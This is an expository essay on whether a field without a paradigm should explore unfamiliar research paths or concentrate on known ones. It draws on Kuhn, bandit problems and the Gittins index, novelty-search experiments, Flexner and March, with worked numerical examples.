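# Exploring unfamiliar research paths in a field without a paradigm

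## What the choice is, and what it means for a field to have no paradigm

Researchers in a young field regularly have to choose between directions that already look promising and directions that nobody has tried. For example, a group of four people with money for one more year can spend it on the approach that everyone they talk to thinks is promising, or on an untried one that may well come to nothing. The group is too small to do both properly.

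A *known path* is a research direction that people have already worked on and judge promising. An *unfamiliar path* is one that people have rarely or never tried, and whose usefulness is unclear. In a mature science, textbooks, standard methods, and referees who roughly agree about what a good result looks like would help the four decide. The decision is harder in a field that has none of these, which is usually called *pre-paradigmatic*.

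### Kuhn's account of the period before a paradigm

The term "paradigm" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), in which the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn defined paradigms as scientific achievements that for a time give a community its model problems and solutions. He arrived at the idea during a year among social scientists. He was surprised that they openly disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate, because physicists and chemists seldom did. A pre-paradigmatic field is one whose members share no settled concepts, methods or standards of success.

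In *The Route to Normal Science*, the book's second chapter, Kuhn tells the early history of optics and electricity. Before Newton, no single view of light was generally accepted. One school thought light was particles coming off bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others thought the eye itself sent something out. Each school treated the phenomena its theory explained best as central, and either made ad hoc additions to explain the rest or left them for later. Writers had no common body of belief to take for granted, so each rebuilt the subject from its foundations and wrote as much to argue with rival schools as to explain nature.

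Electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century is the better example here, because we can see which ideas each group chose to pursue. Nearly every important experimenter had his own view of what electricity was. One early group held that attraction and the generation of charge by friction were fundamental, and put off work on conduction, which Stephen Gray had only recently discovered. Another group thought of electricity as a fluid and focused on conduction, although their theory did not explain attraction and repulsion well. Several of them had the idea of bottling the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge that at least two investigators developed independently in the early 1740s. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar then became the best argument for the theory that gave the field its first paradigm.

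In 1735, the fluid school saw conduction as a clearly promising path, while the friction school saw it as a side effect that could wait. Neither school had a standard that the other accepted.

Kuhn argues that without a paradigm, or a candidate for one, all the facts that might bear on a subject "are likely to seem equally relevant". Early fact-gathering is therefore nearly random, though biased toward facts that are easy to collect, since people have no reason to seek out harder ones. The natural histories that Francis Bacon and others compiled in the seventeenth century put heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, beside the warmth of dung heaps, which nobody could connect to any theory for a long time. The compilers also left things out. Almost none of the early histories of electricity mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. The compilers did not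 record this effect, which is electrical repulsion, because it looked like mere mechanics.

According to a later chapter, *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, a paradigm gives a community a way to pick problems that it can assume have solutions. Kuhn contrasts such problems with a jigsaw whose pieces are drawn at random from two different boxes. That jigsaw may have no solution, so failing to solve it doesn't test the player's skill. A failed project in a mature science usually counts against the scientist, but in a field without a paradigm the fault might lie with the scientist, the path or the instruments, and often nobody can tell which. Success is also hard to recognise without a paradigm, because a paradigm is the standard by which scientists judge the quality of a proposed solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* entry points out. The four researchers could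 therefore spend their year, fail and not learn why, or they could make progress and be unable to convince anyone outside their own school.

Kuhn himself called his division between the periods before and after a paradigm "much too schematic", and in a 1969 postscript he took part of it back. He wrote that the early schools have paradigms too, and that the kind of paradigm changes when a field matures. The new kind identifies challenging puzzles and guarantees that a clever enough person will solve them. This correction explains how a field without shared standards can still have promising paths. Each school has its own standards, and a path looks promising by the standards of some school. A researcher who hears that everyone thinks a path is promising may therefore be hearing from only one school.

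His choice of cases is a more serious limitation. The cases all come from the physical sciences, and the main ones are fields that did mature. A school that followed its hunch just as stubbornly and got nowhere left no discovery like the Leyden jar for a historian to write about. The history is therefore good evidence that early judgements of relevance can be badly wrong, but we can't learn much from it about how often this happens.

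### The gambler's version of the choice

*Exploration* is work on unfamiliar paths, done partly to learn what they are worth, while *exploitation* is work on the path that now looks best, done for its results. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organisation theorist James March used "exploration" for the pursuit of new possibilities and "exploitation" for the pursuit of old certainties, and asked how an organisation should divide its resources between them.

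The trade-off is clearest in the *bandit problem*, named after the one-armed bandit, a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler has a fixed number of pulls on a row of machines and wants to win as much money as possible. Each machine pays out at random around its own average, which he does not know. With each pull he may win money, and he also learns a little about that machine. If he always plays the machine with the best record so far, he may stay on a mediocre one to the end because a better one happened to pay nothing on its only trial. If he spreads his pulls evenly throughout, he keeps playing machines that he has good reason to think are bad.

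How much he should explore depends on his *horizon*, the number of pulls he has left. On the last pull, he should play whatever looks best, because he can't use anything he learns. With a thousand pulls left, he loses little by trying an untested machine a few times, and if it turns out to be the best, he can play it for the rest of the night. Even this simple problem is hard to solve exactly. Allied scientists worked on it during the Second World War and, according to the mathematician Peter Whittle, found it so intractable that someone proposed dropping it over Germany to waste German scientists' time too. The statistician Herbert Robbins gave the problem its modern form in 1952.

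The bandit problem partly describes the four researchers' situation, with research paths as the machines and years of work as the pulls. It can make sense for them to try a path that looks worse than the best known one because of what they might learn from it, but this reason weakens as time runs out.

### Where research stops resembling a row of slot machines

Unlike the gambler, who can count the machines, researchers in a young field don't have a full list of their options. In 1735 nobody had thought of putting the electric fluid in a bottle. That became an option because some people believed electricity was a fluid and took the belief seriously, and Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring nature casually or at random would have found the Leyden jar. This blurs the line between exploration and exploitation, because working hard on a path people already favour is one way they find paths nobody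 had thought of.

The gambler can also read the payout, but Kuhn describes two cases in which scientists could not. Some eighteenth-century experimenters measured electrical attraction with pan balances and similar devices, and got numbers that were neither simple nor consistent and that nobody could use. Coulomb later found a simple law with apparatus he had designed to measure the force between point charges. He chose that design because he already held that particles of electric fluid act on one another at a distance. A gambler who had seen only the pan-balance results would have wrongly given up on measuring the force. In the twentieth century, physicists recorded peaks in the scattering of electrons and saw no significance in them. They recognised the peaks as a sign of the electron's wavelength only after a theory predicted that matter in motion behaves like a wave.

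Research paths also differ from slot machines in that people change a path by working on it. They build instruments for it, train students in it and find out which of its problems are tractable. Kuhn describes even a successful paradigm as largely a promise of success at the start, which later research fulfils. If he is right, part of a path's value comes from the work people put into it, so a brief trial will tend to understate that value.

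The lesson about the horizon still holds, but we can no longer assume that a short trial gives a fair reading. If trials mislead, researchers learn less from each year of exploring than the bandit problem suggests. But the known path's reputation also rests on trials, so it deserves less trust too.

### What "useless" can mean

People who want more exploration usually concede that many unfamiliar paths will prove useless, but "useless" can describe outcomes with very different consequences. A group may work for a year without a result and be unable to say whether there was nothing to find or they searched badly. The work may establish a truth that nobody needs, such as the temperature of a dung heap. Or it may produce a negative result, which shows that the path does not lead where people hoped, convincingly enough for others to stop considering it.

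Only the negative result helps researchers decide where to go next. A year that yields nothing is wasted. An unneeded truth may find a use later, as the electron peaks did, but until then it doesn't help anyone choose a path.

A failed attempt in a pre-paradigmatic field may teach researchers little, so exploration can waste effort. To rule out a path, researchers need enough agreement on method to be confident that a competent attempt would have worked if the path were any good, and a pre-paradigmatic field is short of that agreement. For example, the messy numbers from the pan balances did not establish that electrical attraction follows no simple law, and anyone who read them as a negative result would have abandoned a very good path.

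Even a sound negative result may be worth little. A year spent getting one saves nine years of work if nine other groups were each about to spend a year on the same path, but it saves none if nobody else was going to work on it. Unfamiliar paths are by definition ones that few people work on, so the saving will often be small. It is larger when a path is untried but much discussed, or when the result counts against a whole family of similar ideas.

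### Who is choosing, and equal in what respect

"Equal weight" is also ambiguous, and the sensible reading changes with the person who has to act on it.

A researcher has time for only a few serious projects in her career. Suppose she sees twenty candidate paths and has fifty working weeks. If she split her time equally, each path would get two and a half weeks, and she would learn almost nothing about most of them. But she can give the paths equal *first attention*, considering the unfamiliar ones as seriously as the known ones through a few days of reading or a quick trial. She can then divide the rest of her time very unequally.

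A funder can back many groups at once and let a few successes make up for the failures, so equal *effort*, in money and working time, is a real option for a funder. That effort could be divided equally between individual paths or between two classes, exploitation of known paths and exploration of unfamiliar ones. Suppose a field has two known paths and eighteen unfamiliar ones. Equal money for each path would put 90 per cent of the budget into the unfamiliar ones. Equal money for each class would give each known path 25 per cent and each unfamiliar path a little under 3 per cent. Dividing by path is unworkable, because nobody can list the unfamiliar paths and the split would change whenever someone thought of a new one, so the claim worth arguing about is the one about equal effort between the classes.

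A whole field chooses only in a loose sense. Nobody runs it, and its spread over different paths results from many separate decisions about jobs, papers and grants. Its members do collectively control esteem, through whom they hire, cite and take seriously. Equal esteem means judging work on an unfamiliar path by how well people did it, regardless of whether the path was in favour or the work succeeded. Kuhn observes that once a field has a paradigm, the profession simply ignores people who cling to the older views. Before then, the field has no agreed grounds for ignoring anyone, so equal esteem is easier to defend than equal effort. But it is harder to practise than to defend, because judging how well someone did the work also requires standards.

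One can accept equal first attention and equal esteem and still reject equal effort. Effort is where the positions really part.

The equal-weight position is that in a field without a paradigm, unfamiliar paths as a class should get as much effort as the promising known ones, because nobody can judge promise reliably enough to justify favouring the known ones. The concentration position is that most of the effort should go to the best current leads, because only people who commit to a path get results from it, as Kuhn thought. The third position is that no fixed share is right, because the best division depends on the payoffs: whether results add up or only the best one counts, how unequal they are, and how long people will have to use them.

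## The case for giving unfamiliar paths equal weight

One argument for giving unfamiliar paths equal weight works even if people judge a path's promise accurately, and it requires only a little arithmetic.

### Researchers can leave a path that fails

Suppose the four researchers' known path produces results they value at 0.5 a year, on whatever scale they use. An unfamiliar path yields 1 a year if it is good and nothing if it isn't. They think it has a 30 per cent chance of being good, and one year's work will show them whether it is. The unfamiliar path yields 0.3 a year on average, so if they had to pick one path and stay on it permanently, they should pick the known one.

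But they are free to leave the unfamiliar path. If it fails, they lose a year and go back to the known path. If it is good, they earn twice as much every year after that. They expect 0.3 in the first year. In each later year they have a 30 per cent chance of earning 1 and a 70 per cent chance of earning 0.5, which averages 0.65. Over T years, trying the unfamiliar path first yields 0.3 + 0.65(T − 1), while staying on the known path yields 0.5T.

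| Horizon in years | Stay on the known path | Try the unfamiliar path first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.90 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 |

The trial is expected to lose 0.2 in the first year and gain 0.15 in each year after that, so it comes out ahead over three years or more. The gain comes from *option value*, the value of being free to continue on a path if it proves good and to drop it if not. Without that freedom, ten years on the unfamiliar path would be worth only 3.

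Over ten years, seven in ten groups that make this bet will find nothing and finish with 4.5 instead of 5, while the other three will finish with 10. So even if most unfamiliar paths prove useless, people may still have been right to try them.

If the four researchers have money for only one year and count only their own results, they should stay on the known path. But a funder who expects to support the field for ten years should want them to try the unfamiliar one, because somebody can use the answer in the remaining nine years. A field may explore too little simply because its researchers have shorter horizons than the people who could use their findings.

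### The Gittins index

We can compare plans directly when there are only two paths, but twenty unfamiliar paths, each with its own chances and payoffs, allow far too many plans to compare. In the 1970s the mathematician John Gittins proved that, for a large class of these problems, known as bandit problems, the best plan is to score each path without looking at the others and always work on the one with the highest score. The result surprised people. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* repeats Peter Whittle's story of an eminent colleague who, when asked what he would say if someone had solved the bandit problem, replied that it wasn't the kind of problem that could be solved. One of Weber's examples is a researcher dividing time among favourite open problems.

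The score is the *Gittins index*. To find it, we compare the path with an imaginary one that yields the same known amount every year. The index is the amount at which we wouldn't mind which of the two we started on. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) treat this comparison between an uncertain option and an equivalent certain one as the central idea, and recommend it even for problems where the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

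The theorem replaces the fixed horizon with a *discount factor* d, a number between 0 and 1. A result next year counts d times as much as the same result this year. We can read d as the chance that people will still have a use for the results a year from now. If d is 0.9, they can expect about ten useful years, counting this one.

Suppose an unfamiliar path yields 1 a year with probability p and otherwise nothing, and one year's work is enough to find out which. The certain path yields c a year.

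- Staying on the certain path for good is worth c / (1 − d).
- If the unfamiliar path is good, starting on it is worth 1 / (1 − d).
- If it is useless, we get nothing for a year and then move to the certain path, which is worth dc / (1 − d).

We are indifferent when c = p + (1 − p)dc. Solving for c gives the index:

p / (1 − d(1 − p))

With p at 0.3 and d at 0.9, the unfamiliar path has an index of 0.81. The known path's index is its guaranteed reward, 0.5. The unfamiliar path therefore scores much higher, although its average reward is lower, and the researchers should prefer it even to a guaranteed 0.8 a year. If the known path yields 0.5 a year, the unfamiliar path is worth trying whenever its chance of success is above about 9 per cent.

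These figures depend heavily on how patient the researchers are. With d at 0.5, the same path has an index of 0.46, so the researchers should stay where they are. If d is zero, only this year counts and the index falls to the plain average of 0.3.

The index can also rank a long shot above an option that looks more promising on its own. In an example from Scully and Terenin, you already hold a prize worth 10 and face two closed boxes, each of which costs 1 to open. One has an even chance of holding 14, the other has a one-in-five chance of holding 18, and each is otherwise empty. You may keep only one prize. If you could open only one box, you should open the likelier one, which gives you 11 on average against 10.6. But if you can open the second box when the first disappoints you, opening the long shot first yields 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for opening the likelier box first. This is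 because if you start with the likelier box and find 14, it isn't worth paying to look for 18, so you give up your chance at the bigger prize. The difference is small, and the example relies on a payoff in which only the best result counts.

All this is a good case for exploring, but not for giving unfamiliar paths equal weight. Researchers who follow the index put all their effort into the path with the highest score until another path overtakes it. Suppose the field has eighteen unfamiliar paths, each with a 30 per cent chance of being good. The researchers should try one after another until one succeeds, which will take three or four trials on average, and then stop exploring. They would give unfamiliar paths far more than equal weight until then, and no weight afterwards.

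The calculation also requires numbers that a pre-paradigmatic field doesn't have. Scully and Terenin point out that the player knows every box's odds from the start and learns only what is inside the boxes she opens. Researchers in a young field may not know whether a path's chance of success is 30 per cent or 3 per cent. At 3 per cent the index is 0.24, and the known path is clearly the better choice.

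If the researchers need three years instead of one to recognise a good path, trying the unfamiliar path first is worthwhile only over a period of eight years or more. If a trial can mislead them, they may also drop a good path and never return to it.

Finally, the theorem assumes that a path doesn't change while nobody works on it, and that work on one path doesn't affect the others. Neither assumption is quite true of research, where a new instrument may change the prospects of several paths at once. An unfamiliar path still has option value despite these problems, but the formula can't determine the right share of effort to give it.

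### When nobody can rank the paths

Another argument for equal weight is based on that lack of numbers. A funder in 1735 who took the friction school's advice would not have funded research on conduction, and could not have known that this was a mistake.

If nobody in a field can tell good paths from bad ones, the reputation of the known paths depends only on who happened to work on them. A funder who gives those paths nine-tenths of the money is treating chance as evidence. A funder who treats all paths equally at least avoids assuming that the known ones are better.

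This reasoning resembles the *principle of indifference*, an old rule in probability theory that possibilities should get the same probability if you have no reason to think one is more likely than another. Applied to research, the rule means that each path should start with the same chance of being good.

However, equal chances do not by themselves justify equal effort. Suppose two paths each yield 0.5 per unit of effort on average, and we can't tell them apart. We expect 0.5 per unit whether we split our effort evenly or put it all into one path. Complete ignorance therefore gives us no reason to favour either path or to divide our effort equally. To justify an even split, we need a further premise, for example that each extra person on a path adds less than the one before.

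A different premise is that learning has value. In one of Weber's examples, the success rates of the drugs are unknown, and every rate from zero to one is equally likely at the start. This is about as close as the mathematics can get to representing complete ignorance. The expected success rate of such a drug is 0.5, but its index is 0.70 when d is 0.9, because a good drug can be used again and a bad one dropped.

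An old treatment that has succeeded half the time over a very long record has an index of 0.50. The doctor should try the new drug first. If it succeeds once, its index rises to 0.80. If it fails once, the index falls to 0.50, and the doctor has no reason to prefer either treatment. If it fails twice, the index falls to 0.38, and the doctor should go back to the old one.

In this model, not knowing how well the unfamiliar option works is a strong reason to try it first. But that advantage can disappear after a single failure. The case for equal weight depended on having no results, so someone who kept giving both treatments to equal numbers of patients would be ignoring the evidence. The argument is much stronger for equal effort at the start than for equal effort year after year.

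Another well-known difficulty with the principle of indifference is that its answer depends on how we list the possibilities. If a path can be either good or useless, the principle gives it a 50 per cent chance of being good. But a useless path can end in no result, an unneeded truth or a negative result. If we list those separately, there are four possibilities, and the chance of a good path drops to 25 per cent even though nothing about the path has changed.

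If the known path has a value of 0.5, both figures are far above the 9 per cent threshold, so the choice of list doesn't affect the decision. But if the known path has a value of 0.8, the threshold is about 29 per cent, which lies between the two figures, so the researchers should explore on one list and not on the other.

People who argue for equal weight because nobody knows which paths will work also tend to concede that many unfamiliar paths will prove useless. That doesn't fit well with treating every path as equally likely to succeed or fail. They can reasonably reply that they know roughly how often such paths succeed, but can't tell which ones will. The decision then depends on the success rate, which somebody has to estimate. It also depends on whether experts can judge a path's promise at all, which is an empirical question. Even a weak ability to rank paths would be a reason to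 favour some of them.

### Discoveries that don't look like progress

Even if researchers can tell which path seems to bring them closest to what they want, they might do badly by following it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that the steps that lead to a goal, which they call stepping stones, may look like steps away from it. They use the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together to get out. The more ambitious the goal, they argue, the harder it is to recognise the stepping stones in advance.

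Lehman and Stanley tested this with simulated robots in mazes. A program started with 250 small neural networks, each of which steered a robot by turning sensor readings into movements. The program tested the networks, copied the highest-scoring ones with small random changes, and repeated the process for up to 250,000 tests. They varied only how the program scored the networks.

In *objective-driven search*, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. In *novelty search*, it scored higher the further it finished from where other robots had finished, including earlier robots whose finishing places the program had archived. The goal's location did not affect this score. A control version gave robots random scores.

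The mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal. A robot in one of these dead ends scored well on closeness, but it had to go back and finish further from the goal before it could get closer. The detour was especially long in the hard maze. Lehman and Stanley also made a version of the hard maze with two outer walls removed, so robots could wander into empty space.

| Maze | Novelty search | Objective-driven search | Random scores |
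|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 39 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, unenclosed | 5 of 100 runs | 2 of 100 runs | not reported |

Novelty search, which ignores the goal, solved the hard maze almost every time, while objective-driven search did no better than scoring the robots at random. Both methods always solved the medium maze, but objective-driven search took roughly 56,000 tests and novelty search took 18,000. Lehman and Stanley found a similar advantage when they evolved a two-legged robot to walk. The best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average over 50 runs, and those from objective-driven search covered 2.88. Novelty search doesn't reward walking far, but once the program has found the easy ways to fall over, a robot has to stay up for a while to do something new.

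This is good evidence that a sensible measure of progress can make a search fail. The comparison with random scores also shows that exploring well is different from trying things at random. The program had a record of what earlier robots had done and used it to try something different. It is hard for a field to do the same when researchers don't report their failed attempts, because others will unknowingly repeat them.

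The experiments are much weaker evidence about how a research field should divide its effort. Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be misleading, so the results don't show how often real problems are misleading. Novelty search also needed about 35,000 tests, on average, to solve the hard maze. That is easy in a simulation, but a field that manages a few dozen serious projects a year can't search this way. The program also checked whether each robot had reached the goal, but in a field without shared standards, someone might reach the goal without anyone recognising it.

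The unenclosed maze is the most troubling case for the analogy. Without outer walls, a robot could always finish somewhere new by driving a little further out, and it learned nothing about mazes by doing so. A young field is similarly open, because there is nearly always another topic that nobody has studied, and a researcher whom colleagues reward only for being different can keep finding one. But this result doesn't support concentrating on the objective either. Rewarding novelty succeeded 5 times in 100 and rewarding progress toward the objective succeeded twice, a difference too small to mean much.

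Novelty search also depends on how novelty is measured. When Lehman and Stanley set the program to treat two robots as alike if they finished equally far from the goal, it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different parts of the maze counted as the same, so the program missed useful steps. Novelty search works well when someone has already chosen the right way to tell attempts apart, and people in a pre-paradigmatic field disagree about how to do that.

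Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to infer that novelty search is simply better, and note that it doesn't improve a solution once it has found one. They suggest exploring with novelty search first, then using an objective to refine the most promising results.

In slides for a workshop on innovation, Stanley describes how people arrived at images, including one of a skull, by choosing intermediate pictures that interested them for other reasons. When he gave a program the finished image as its target, the program failed to reproduce it even after 30,000 generations. He concludes that stepping stones "almost never resemble the final product" and calls the story universal, but a handful of images isn't enough evidence for such a broad claim.

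### Flexner's useless knowledge

The best-known historical version of the argument is Abraham Flexner's essay *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), which he wrote in his last year as director of the Institute for Advanced Study (Der Standard, 2017). Flexner argued that most of the great discoveries that proved useful came from people who wanted to satisfy their curiosity and had no use in mind.

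Flexner recounts a conversation with George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who named the radio pioneer Marconi as the most useful worker in science. Flexner replied that Marconi had added only the last technical detail. He gave the credit to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetism in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected electromagnetic waves in 1887 and 1888. Neither Maxwell nor Hertz cared whether the work was useful.

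Another of his cases is Paul Ehrlich, who as a medical student in Strasbourg neglected his dissections and covered his desk with spots of coloured dye. When his professor asked what he was doing, Ehrlich said he was just trying things, and the professor left him alone. Another student later used Ehrlich's experiments to stain bacteria, which helped to tell them apart. Ehrlich went on to develop the stains that hospitals used to examine blood.

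Flexner admits that this freedom will support some harmless cranks and waste some money, but he thinks the waste is trivial next to the gains. He writes that all the waste in the development of bacteriology is nothing compared with the benefits of what Pasteur, Koch, Ehrlich and others discovered.

That is the right sort of comparison, because it weighs all the resources put into a science against its total benefit. But Flexner makes it for a science that succeeded, and he doesn't count the students who played with dyes, or with anything else, and produced nothing. Every professor should leave students who play like this alone if one in ten makes a discovery like Ehrlich's, but perhaps not if only one in a million does, and Flexner's stories are compatible with either rate. Kuhn's history of electricity has the same weakness.

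Useless knowledge also differs from unfamiliar paths. By useless, Flexner means done without a practical purpose, and much of the work he praises was on problems that scientists already thought important. He describes Faraday as taking up difficulties left by Oersted, Ampère and Wollaston, and Hertz as solving the one remaining scientific problem. Hertz had no practical aim, but he was pursuing a promising lead in physics. Ehrlich's work with dyes is a much better example of exploration.

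One of Flexner's own examples is a discovery made while exploiting a known process. At Count Chardonnet's rayon factory in Besançon, the water meant to harden the fibres stopped by accident, and workers found that spinning went better without it. Surprises can therefore come from routine work as well as from untried directions. To support equal weight, Flexner would have to show that surprises come more often, or are worth more, when people leave the known path on purpose.

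### Why organisations drift towards what they already know

The arguments so far concern what people should do on reflection. March argues that, in practice, ordinary learning from experience moves organisations towards exploitation, and that each step can be sensible even when the result is bad.

An organisation learns by repeating what worked. The returns from exploration are less certain than those from exploitation, come later, and often go to someone other than the people who did the work. So people learn the value of exploitation more quickly and clearly from experience.

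Practice then makes the difference larger. People get better at what they do often, which improves their results and leads them to do it more. March warns that an organisation can become so good at an inferior activity that it never takes up a superior one.

A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose a laboratory's yearly results equal the potential of its method multiplied by its skill with that method. Its old method has a potential of 10 and its skill is 0.8, so it produces 8. A new method has a potential of 15, but the laboratory's skill with it is only 0.4, so it would produce 6. Each year of practice with a method adds 0.1 to the skill, up to a maximum of 1. If the laboratory switches, it produces less in each of the first three years than if it had stayed, and its total output doesn't overtake until the sixth. Anyone who judges the new method after a year or two will drop it,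 because its results up to then will be worse.

March also built a simulation of how an organisation and its members learn from each other. The model represents reality as 30 features, each set to 1 or −1. Fifty members start with random beliefs about these features, and the organisation has an official set of beliefs, which he calls its code. Members gradually adopt the code, while the code moves towards the majority view of the members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. In the end everybody holds the same beliefs, though some of those beliefs may be wrong.

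March found that organisations ended up knowing more when their members were slow to adopt the code, the organisation's official view. Members who accept the code quickly become better informed, since it is more accurate than the average person. But the code can be improved only by drawing on people who disagree with it, so it stops improving once everyone accepts it. A mix of fast and slow learners did better than a group whose members all learned at the same average rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit, so no individual has an obvious reason to learn slowly. An organisation that leaves the choice to its members may therefore have too few slow learners.

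New recruits can have a similar effect. In organisations that trained members quickly, moderate turnover improved the code, although the newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. Turnover mattered even more when March let reality change over time. Moderate turnover then kept the code fairly accurate. Without turnover, the code first became more accurate and then fell to chance level, because everyone agreed and nobody could notice that reality had changed.

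If this drift is real, a funder who fixes exploration's share in advance would protect it from later cuts made for good short-term reasons. This may be the most practical argument for equal weight, because it doesn't require anyone to know which unfamiliar paths are good.

But March gives no reason to set the share at half. He shows why an organisation is likely to explore less than it should, but not how much it should explore. He also warns that organisations that only explore have "too many undeveloped new ideas" and are not especially good at anything. In his model, turnover made the code worse when members were already slow to adopt it, because people left before their good ideas could spread.

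It is hard to say which kind of organisation a pre-paradigmatic field resembles. March was writing about organisations such as firms, and *Revisiting James March (1991)*, a review of later research, warns that anyone extending his ideas to a new domain should define that domain clearly. A field without a paradigm has no single code. Its members belong to rival schools and are slow to accept one another's views, so the field as a whole looks like the slow-learning organisation, where more newcomers did harm. Yet each school may train its own students quickly and thoroughly, in which case it could benefit from more outsiders.

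The model also assumes that the organisation can identify members whose beliefs are more accurate than its code, an ability that a field without a paradigm largely lacks. The code learns only from those members, which is why disagreement is so valuable in the model. A field that can't tell which of its dissenters are right may keep plenty of them and still learn little.

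## The case for concentrating on the most promising known paths

People can accept that organisations drift towards what they already know and still think a field should put most of its effort into the most promising known paths. Researchers who call a path promising can usually point to some evidence, such as an experiment that half worked or a method that solved an easier version of the problem, but nobody can do that for an untried path. The evidence for the known path may be weak, but a young field has little evidence of any kind, and ignoring some of it seems wasteful.

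### Most new directions fail

The physicist Michael Nielsen distinguishes two styles of research. Early adopters enter a field before people agree on its big problems, what counts as a result, and why the subject matters, while late adopters enter after these things are settled. He estimates that for every field that becomes established, a dozen "promising" young fields fizzle out. We remember Einstein's early work on quantum mechanics, but most early adopters are unknown because their fields soon die out.

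Nielsen guesses that for every promising new field that survives, a dozen fail, which is a success rate of about 8 per cent. The figure is rough, since Nielsen offers it in passing and didn't count anything. In a field without a paradigm, the known path may well be one of these promising new fields, so the failure rate should lower our hopes for it too. The known path keeps an advantage only if work on it has already produced something that a doomed path probably wouldn't have.

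Nielsen also lists what early adopters give up, including a large pool of colleagues, conferences, grants and jobs. In return, they can play with fundamental questions without much background, have a good chance of making progress, and needn't worry much about someone else publishing first. People can make plenty of progress in a field that nobody later needs, so a good chance of progress is consistent with a dozen failures for each success.

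A path that looks unfamiliar may also have been tried already. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth advises newcomers to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. He repeats Adam Shimi's remark that most people who look for an untried direction end up taking the most obvious one, which everyone has tried. If those attempts failed and went unreported, a newcomer may not know about them.

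Suppose a path has a 10 per cent chance of being good, and a competent group that tries a good path has a 50 per cent chance of recognising that it's good. If three groups have already tried this path and quietly given up, its chance of being good is only a little over 1 per cent. A newcomer who thinks nobody has tried it will still put the chance at 10 per cent.

Wentworth recommends using knowledge that others in the field lack. He drew on systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics, among other subjects. If an idea requires an unusual combination of training, it is less likely that others have already tried it and left their failures unreported. So the argument from hidden failures, though strong against untried ideas that would occur to anyone, is much weaker against ideas that would occur to few people.

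Following up an existing discovery can also yield more per attempt than looking for a new one. Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025) modelled this with a game in *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*. Four players search a board of hexagons, 5 per cent of which hide treasure. The treasures lie in clusters of three. The first one found in each cluster pays 320, and the other two pay 80 each. A blind search succeeds about one time in twenty, so it pays 16 on average. A search beside a known treasure succeeds at least one time in three and pays about 27 on average. Each search costs between 5 and 35, depending on the round. When a search costs 20, a player who counts only the immediate reward should follow up a find but shouldn't search blind.

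But each first find makes two follow-ups possible, and the players soon run out of follow-ups if nobody searches blind. If we count all three treasures, a blind search is worth up to 24, minus the cost of finding the other two, so the comparison is much closer than 27 against 16. Lampert and colleagues also chose these numbers to represent research rather than measuring them. They cite earlier experiments in which people explored too little when exploring usually disappointed but occasionally brought a large reward. If researchers behave the same way, they will favour known paths more than the odds justify.

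### Starting with the best lead

The argument for depth is that a path often yields nothing until people have worked on it for years. Suppose a group has twelve years and each path takes three years of work. The known path works with probability 0.4 and each unfamiliar path with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Suppose also, for now, that every success is equally valuable.

If the group tries six paths for two years each, it finishes none of them. If it tries four unfamiliar paths properly, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. Replacing one of these with the known path, which has a 40 per cent chance of success, raises that to 1 − (0.6 × 0.9³), or about 56 per cent.

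| Plan | Success by year 3 | By year 6 | By year 9 | By year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known path first, then three unfamiliar | 40% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Three unfamiliar paths, then the known one | 10% | 19% | 27% | 56% |
| Four unfamiliar paths | 10% | 19% | 27% | 34% |

The order in which the group tries the paths doesn't affect its chance of success by year twelve, provided it includes the known path at some point, but it greatly affects how soon success is likely to come. If the money runs out after six years, a group that started with the known path will have had a 46 per cent chance of success, compared with 19 per cent for a group that left it until last. Earlier success also leaves more time to use the result. If failures count as zero years, the first group can expect 4.1 years of use within the twelve, and the second 1.7.

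Even if the known path's chance of success is 0.2 rather than 0.4, including it raises the group's overall chance from 34 to 42 per cent. If its reputation is undeserved and its chance is 0.1, the same as the others, the group loses nothing by starting there.

This result differs from the earlier calculation, in which the researchers did better by trying the unfamiliar path first, because the assumptions are different. Earlier, the known path gave a steady return and the unfamiliar one might have yielded twice as much, so only the unfamiliar path had option value. Here the known path is also uncertain, but it is the most likely to succeed. If success on an unfamiliar path were worth many times more, trying that path first could again be better.

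The example also supports concentration less than it first appears to. A group that starts with the known path and stops searching when something works will spend three years on that path and an average of 4.9 years on unfamiliar ones before it succeeds or the twelve years run out. So even this group will usually do a lot of exploring. If it instead stays on the known path for all twelve years, and the extra years can't make a failed path work, its chance of success is only 40 per cent.

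Concentrating on the most promising known paths requires people to leave a path when it fails. That is hard after three years of building instruments and training students for it, especially if nobody can tell whether the path or the work was at fault. A funder could make leaving easier by agreeing on a review date with researchers at the start.

### How commitment can produce novelty

Thomas Kuhn had a different reason for staying on a known path. At a 1959 conference in Utah on identifying scientific talent, according to Kindi's account, psychologists stressed divergent thinking, the freedom to explore different possibilities and directions. Kuhn told them that creativity in science depends equally on convergent thinking, which works within what a community already accepts. He called the conflict between the two the "essential tension".

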